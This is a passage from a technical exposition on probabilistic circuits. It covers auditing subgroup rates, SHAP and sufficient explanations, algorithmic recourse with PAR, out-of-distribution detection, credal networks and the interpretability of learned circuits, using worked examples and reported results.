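But correcting an attribute is an observation, not an intervention. If a doctor tells a model that a patient has lung cancer, the model should assign a higher probability to the patient being a smoker, whereas an intervention would leave that probability unchanged. The experiments could not show this difference because Chen and Zhao corrected each attribute only after correcting all its parents (its direct causes), so intervening gave the same probabilities as conditioning. The improvement shows that updating the other attributes helps, but an ordinary circuit for the same distribution, conditioned on the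 corrections, would have given the same probabilities.

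## What can be inspected and trusted in a learned circuit?

Even for a reader who draws no causal conclusions from a learned circuit, it helps to ask separately whether the circuit's answers follow from its model, whether the model fits the world, and whether the circuit's parts mean what the reader takes them to mean. The seven-node sum-product network for the rain table correctly calculates an 80% chance of rain in the second town when it rains in the first. This may still be a poor forecast if the climate has changed since the records began. Even a good forecast wouldn't show that the two branches of the root correspond to real kinds of day.

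Smoothness and decomposability guarantee that a circuit computes marginals exactly, and determinism extends this guarantee to other queries. No property of the graph guarantees that the model fits the data well. Determinism can also make a circuit easier to interpret, because a reader can name the branches of a sum that separates cases by observed variables.

### Questioning the model directly

In *Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams*, Kisa, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2014) fitted the previous section's circuit to the choices of 100 students among Logic, Knowledge Representation, Probability and Artificial Intelligence (AI). An auditor can use it to find what share of the Logic students also take AI. The circuit returns 0.03 when Logic and AI are set to taken and the other two courses are left open, and 0.3 when only Logic is set, so the share is 10%. Among students who don't take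 Logic, it is 0.64/0.7, or 91%. Subgroup rates in a model of loan decisions can be computed the same way, with a group of applicants in place of the Logic students.

The auditor can also check the rule that nobody may take AI without Probability. With AI set to taken and Probability to not taken, the circuit returns exactly 0, which rules out all four combinations of the other two courses at once. Drawing a million students from the model and finding no violation would show only that violations are rare. The circuit's answers must also agree with one another, since they all come from one distribution. For example, the two subgroup rates for AI, weighted by 0.3 and 0.7, give 67%, the model's overall rate. Separate classifiers trained for each question could easily give rates that don't match.

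Answering each question takes little compute, but an auditor still has to choose which subgroups to check. A subgroup can fix each variable to either value or leave it open, so thirty binary variables give about 2 × 10^14 subgroups.

Some questions involve two circuits, such as finding the average score over a population when one circuit represents the population and the other the scoring rule. Vergari and colleagues call two smooth and decomposable circuits compatible if their products with the same scope split it in the same way, possibly after regrouping the factors. A computer can multiply compatible circuits into a single decomposable one, of size at most proportional to the product of their sizes, and then sum it over all assignments to get the average. Additive ensembles of decision trees, which are common in credit scoring, are compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit,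 so an auditor can compute their exact average score for any subgroup of the modelled population.

An auditor might also want to know how much a model changed in its last update. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this as the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Computing it is easy if the circuits are compatible and deterministic, but #P-hard in general without determinism. On circuits learned from benchmark data, it took about four seconds for Plants and about a minute for DNA, the slowest case. The DNA computation produced an intermediate circuit with more than three million edges.

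### Explaining a single decision

Explanations of individual decisions need stronger conditions. The SHAP score, a popular kind of explanation, measures how much each feature contributed to a model's output for one person. We start from the average output, fix the person's features one at a time, record how much each step changes the expected output, and average each feature's changes over all possible orders.

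Suppose a scheme admits anyone with qualification A or qualification B. Half of the applicants have A and half have B, independently, so the average output is 0.75. For an applicant with A but not B, fixing A first raises the expected output to 1, and fixing B then changes nothing. Fixing B first lowers it to 0.5, and fixing A then raises it to 1. A's score is the average of its two effects, 0.25 and 0.5, which is 0.375. B's score is the average of 0 and −0.25, which is −0.125. The scores sum to 0.25, the difference between this applicant's output and the average.

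With n features, there are 2^n sets of features to consider when computing SHAP scores. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the scores can still be computed in polynomial time if the features are independent and a deterministic, decomposable circuit computes the yes-or-no decision. Such circuits include decision trees and can be exponentially smaller than equivalent trees.

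The assumption of independent features is essential. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that the scores become intractable when the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, even for linear models. Marginals are easy to compute in a naive Bayes model, so easy marginals don't guarantee easy SHAP scores. A SHAP score combines exponentially many conditional expectations, and when the features are dependent, computing each one requires dividing by a different probability.

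*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) finds that computing Shapley values is computationally hard for neural networks and for classifiers that combine many trees, even when the features are independent. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm for tensor trains, which compute a function by multiplying a chain of matrices. Tensor trains can express more than the models that already had efficient algorithms.

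A sufficient explanation is a set of a person's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. For an applicant with both qualifications, A alone is sufficient. We can check this with the circuit a × (b + b̄) + ā × b. With A fixed and B open, it returns 2, which is the number of ways to fill in B, so all of them lead to admission. To find an explanation, we can start from all the features and drop them one at a time, keeping only those whose removal breaks the guarantee. This takes one pass through the circuit per feature and gives an explanation with no unnecessary features, though perhaps not the shortest one. The method relies on determinism to count correctly. The non-deterministic circuit a × (b + b̄) + b × (a + ā) returns 3 here instead of 2.

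| Question | Conditions that make it easy |
|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities and subgroup rates | smooth, decomposable |
| Most probable assignment; entropy (the model's overall uncertainty) | smooth, decomposable, deterministic |
| Average score of a rule over a population | circuits for both, compatible |
| Divergence between two models | compatible, both deterministic |
| Sufficient explanation of a yes-or-no decision | decision circuit decomposable and deterministic |
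| SHAP scores of a yes-or-no decision | the same, and independent features |

All these questions are computationally hard in general when the conditions fail.

### Suggesting a way to a different decision

Algorithmic recourse tells a rejected applicant which changes would have led to acceptance. A useful suggestion must describe a realistic person, and *PAR* (Sabu, S and Krishnan, 2026) checks this with two sum-product networks, one learned from accepted cases and the other from rejected ones. A neural network then learns to propose changes that flip the classifier's decision and produce a profile that is likely among accepted cases but unlikely among rejected ones. Features the applicant cannot change stay fixed, and a short local search then removes unnecessary changes.

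The circuits give the exact likelihood of every proposal and exact gradients for training. The search for the best proposal is approximate, because finding the most probable acceptable profile is a constrained version of the hard maximisation problem described earlier.

Sabu and her co-authors compared PAR with several methods on census data (Adult) and two sets of credit records. The closest competitor, LiCE, also uses a sum-product network but solves an optimisation problem for each applicant.

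| Data | Method | Decision flipped | Features changed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | LiCE | 92.0% | 2.9 | 17.7 s |
| | PAR | 98.5% | 3.3 | 1.1 s |
| German Credit | LiCE | 99.1% | 1.2 | 2.9 s |
| | PAR | 100% | 3.6 | 1.0 s |
| Give Me Some Credit | LiCE | 6.1% | 5.2 | 122.5 s |
| | PAR | 99.2% | 2.2 | 1.3 s |

The gain in speed is clear. PAR's suggestions also had higher likelihoods on all three data sets, but this comparison is unreliable. PAR sorts continuous features into bins, while LiCE uses the raw values, and the study scored each method with a classifier and a circuit for its own version of the data. The comparison therefore sets probabilities over bins against densities over raw values, which are different quantities. The difference in classifiers also affects the share of decisions flipped.

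In a more informative test within PAR, the researchers trained the proposal network only on likelihood, with no feedback from the classifier, and left out the local search. The network's suggestions flipped 87% of decisions on Adult but 18% on Give Me Some Credit and 5% on German Credit. A profile that is typical of accepted people can still fail the classifier. The circuit also doesn't predict what else would change if an applicant followed the advice, which is a causal question.

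### Exact answers about unfamiliar data

Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, found that exact inference does not protect circuits from the overconfidence of neural networks, although researchers had often assumed it did. They trained circuits to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers and then showed them photographs of other things. Their warning sign was high entropy in the predicted class probabilities, which means that a circuit spreads its probability over many digits. A threshold that accepted 95% of the house numbers flagged only 24% of the photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes.

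Exact inference alone can produce this kind of overconfidence. In the earlier circuit, the second town's temperature is Gaussian, centred on 12 °C when the first town is wet and 18 °C when it is dry. Suppose the thermometer breaks and shows 40 °C. Both densities are tiny, but the dry-day density is about 17 million times the other, so the model gives a probability above 99.9999% that the first town is dry. The division is correct, but the model has no branch for a broken thermometer.

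In this case the density of the reading itself, about 10^−13, would reveal the fault. This check is less reliable for images. Ventola and her co-authors cite studies in which other deep generative models had trouble distinguishing unfamiliar data from the kind they were trained on.

Their remedy adapts dropout, which randomly removes connections from a network. If the output varies a lot across removals, a user should trust it less. For circuits, they derived formulas that give the output's mean and variance in a single upward pass, exactly for some structures and approximately for others. They scored detection of unfamiliar images from 0 to 100, averaged over all thresholds. The ordinary circuit scored about 30 on each of three image collections, the new method scored 65, 66 and 82, and a hundred random passes scored 69, 70 and 85. At one middling threshold, the new method wrongly rejected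 13% of house numbers and missed 10% of the LSUN photographs. The ordinary circuit's best balance was 29% and 22%.

The variance depends on how the circuit is written, as the rain table shows. Suppose each edge below the root disappears with probability 0.2. For two wet towns, the sum-product network with two branches gets all of its 0.4 from one branch, and the method gives a standard deviation of 0.16. The network with three types of day gets 0.3 from fronts and 0.1 from unsettled days, and its standard deviation is 0.13. Both networks represent the same distribution, so no data could justify trusting one answer more than the other. The formula also doesn't depend on how many observations the weights were learned from. The method's record on images is good evidence that the variance is a useful warning there, but it doesn't measure how well the data support an answer.

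Circuits compute likelihoods exactly, but they can still overfit when training data are scarce. In *A Compositional Theory of Curvature in Probabilistic Circuits*, Suresh, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty that steers training away from settings where small changes in the weights spoil the fit. When circuits were trained on only 1% of the available data, the penalty improved test log-likelihood by about 7% on average over 20 data sets. With half of the data or more, it made test log-likelihood slightly worse.

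### Ranges instead of single numbers

A credal sum-product network replaces each sum's weights with a set of possible weights, so its answers are ranges. *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks* (2019) describes how to calculate each end of a range by working upwards through the network, choosing at each sum the weights that make the value as small or as large as possible. In the rain network, suppose we know only that the weight of the branch for a wet first town is between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the second town's chance of rain in that branch is between 0.7 and 0.9. The probability that both towns are wet is then between 0.28 and 0.54.

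Conditional probabilities need more care. The probability of rain in the second town given rain in the first ranges from 0.7 to 0.9, because the root's weight cancels. Dividing the smallest joint probability, 0.28, by the largest probability of rain in the first town, 0.6, gives 0.47, which no single choice of weights produces. Ventola and her co-authors criticise earlier credal methods for giving up tractable inference for general queries.

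The ranges also don't help with the broken thermometer. Even if the root's weights can vary between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of a dry day stays above 99.9999%. A credal network represents uncertainty about its weights, but not about possibilities that its structure omits.

Circuits can also help analyze credal Bayesian networks, whose probabilities are uncertain. Exact inference methods for these models work well only on small or specially shaped networks. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (2022) translates the inference problem into one on circuits, which gives guaranteed bounds and handles larger networks.

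### What an expert can dispute

Each missing edge in a graphical model is a separate claim that an expert can dispute on its own. A geneticist who thinks the modification also affects the offspring directly can add an arrow from M to C in the mouse network and re-estimate a single table. París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez (2020) pointed out in a survey of sum-product networks that people can build Bayesian networks from causal knowledge, combine that knowledge with data, or construct the network interactively. They wrote that none of this was possible with sum-product networks, although their graphs can sometimes follow a known hierarchy of parts and classes.

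An expert has much less to dispute in a mixture component. The component might have a weight of 0.4 and give each town a 50% chance of rain. The expert can dispute only whether such a group of days exists, and the data may not be enough to settle that, as the three decompositions of the rain table showed. Butz and colleagues write that circuits are "typically harder to interpret" than Bayesian networks, which is a common view.

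This view is reasonable for a small and correct network, but many networks are neither small nor correct. For the ten towns with three types of day, the Markov network needs all 45 possible edges, and an expert could learn little from checking them one by one. The mixture has three components, which a forecaster might well recognise. Butz and colleagues themselves warn that naive conversion of a learned circuit gives "densely connected and rather uninterpretable" Bayesian networks. Even an accurate network can mislead an expert. In the second mouse graph, an expert might well remove the arrow between the unrelated parents, although the graph needs it.

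An expert can also dispute a circuit's answers without understanding its parts. If the circuit gives Logic students a 10% chance of taking AI, a lecturer can judge whether that figure is plausible.

### Parameters with a stated meaning

Probabilistic sentential decision diagrams lie between these cases. They are circuits, but a reader can tell exactly what each parameter means. In the students' circuit, the root divides students into those taking neither Logic nor Knowledge Representation (weight 0.6), those taking Knowledge Representation but not Logic (0.1), and those taking Logic (0.3). Below the Logic branch, another sum separates students not taking Probability (0.6) from those taking it (0.4).

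Kisa and colleagues prove that each such weight is a conditional probability given the node's context, meaning the conditions on the path from the root. Here the context is "takes Logic", so the 0.6 means that 60% of Logic students in the data (18 of 30) don't take Probability.

The proof works because the branches of every sum correspond to mutually exclusive conditions on the courses. Exactly the students who take Logic reach this node, so its distribution is the whole model's distribution restricted to Logic students. If several paths lead to the same node, its context holds when the conditions along any one path hold, and the weight is the same for students on each path. In an ordinary mixture, a student may belong partly to several branches, and no condition on the courses picks out the students who reach a given node.

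An expert can also challenge the independences in the diagram. For example, it implies that among Logic students, taking Knowledge Representation is independent of taking Probability or AI. In the data, five of the six Logic students without Knowledge Representation skip Probability, compared with 13 of the 24 who have it. The model gives both groups a 60% chance of skipping Probability. Six students are too few to show whether the independence is wrong, but a lecturer would know which assumption to question. An ordinary graph over the four courses could not show that the independence holds only among Logic students. It fails among the others because they can take Knowledge Representation only if they also take AI.

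These diagrams also reduce the problem that many circuits can represent the same distribution. Once we fix the tree that determines how the variables are split, each distribution has exactly one compressed diagram. A different tree would give different contexts, but the conditional probabilities in both diagrams would be correct for the distribution.

This meaning also makes ranges for the parameters easier to justify. *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2020) replaces the parameters with sets of values and argues that these sets have a "more principled semantics" than those of credal sum-product networks. A department could say from experience that between 50% and 70% of Logic students skip Probability, but it would have no experience to draw on when setting a range for the weight of an unnamed cluster.

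### Pictures and labels for nodes

For circuits without readable branches, researchers have tried to show what each node has learned. Vergari, Di Mauro and Esposito (2016), in *Visualizing and understanding Sum-Product Networks*, wrote that the practical interpretability of these networks had received "little or no attention". They treated a sum-product network as a sparse neural network in which every unit is labeled by its scope and outputs a valid probability. They visualized nodes in networks trained on images by looking for the values of each node's variables that make its output largest. They also drew random samples from the model.

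They describe the learned features as part-based, in that nodes respond to pieces of an image. The structure partly guarantees this, because a node whose scope is a patch of pixels can only depict that patch. A node's scope reliably identifies the variables it concerns, but it doesn't explain how two components with the same scope differ. They also show that the nodes' values are useful inputs for classification, competitive with those from several neural models, though features can be useful without being understandable.

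*Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models* tries to supply the missing labels. At each sum, its ExSPN algorithm assigns each row of data to the branch that contributes most to the sum's value for that row. It then trains a small decision tree to predict the branch from the observed variables, and the variables that matter most in this tree form the label. The product below the branch shows which variables are independent within it. This gives rules such as "among students who don't write, studying and passing are independent".

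On the Plants data, a circuit with 342 products gave 342 rules. Keeping only rules that covered enough rows and whose labels had a precision and recall of at least 0.7 left 23, with an average of six conditions each. The short list is readable, but it leaves out most of the circuit. Also, up to 30% of the rows that match a label may belong to another branch.

The study also tested the rules on data from three small Bayesian networks with known independences. It counted 10 of 12 rules as correct for two of them and 22 of 25 for the third. In one of the errors, ExSPN produced a rule that burglary and earthquake are independent when a burglar alarm is ringing, although either can set it off. The alarm is a collider, so its two causes are dependent once we know it is ringing.

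The paper comes closest to a test with a human reader in its example from a clinical study of pregnancy. The extracted tree first separates women with gestational diabetes from those without. Body mass index depends on age, race and education among women with the condition, but is independent of the other variables among the rest. A clinician confirmed these independences, but he was one of the paper's co-authors. The independence among women without gestational diabetes is surprising, because body mass index varies with race and education among American women in general. It would be easy to check in other data.

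Another way to make a large circuit manageable is to look only at its most important nodes. Suresh and colleagues use circuit flow, which measures how much each node contributes to explaining a particular input. In the rain circuit, the flow of the front branch on a given day is the model's probability that there was a front. Which nodes are most important depends on how importance is defined, however. In Suresh and colleagues' trained circuits, fewer than 10% of the sums accounted for nearly all of the sensitivity to weights, but often because those sums carried a lot of flow, not because their own mixtures were the most sensitive. Flow shows only that the model uses a node, and the node may still have no counterpart in the world.

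There appears to be no published experiment in which people outside a research team read learned circuits and answer questions about them. A fair experiment would show some participants a circuit and others a Bayesian network for the same distribution, then compare how well each group predicts the model's answers and notices deliberate errors. Until someone runs one, the claim that circuits are harder to interpret is based on what their graphs represent, not on measurements of what readers understand.
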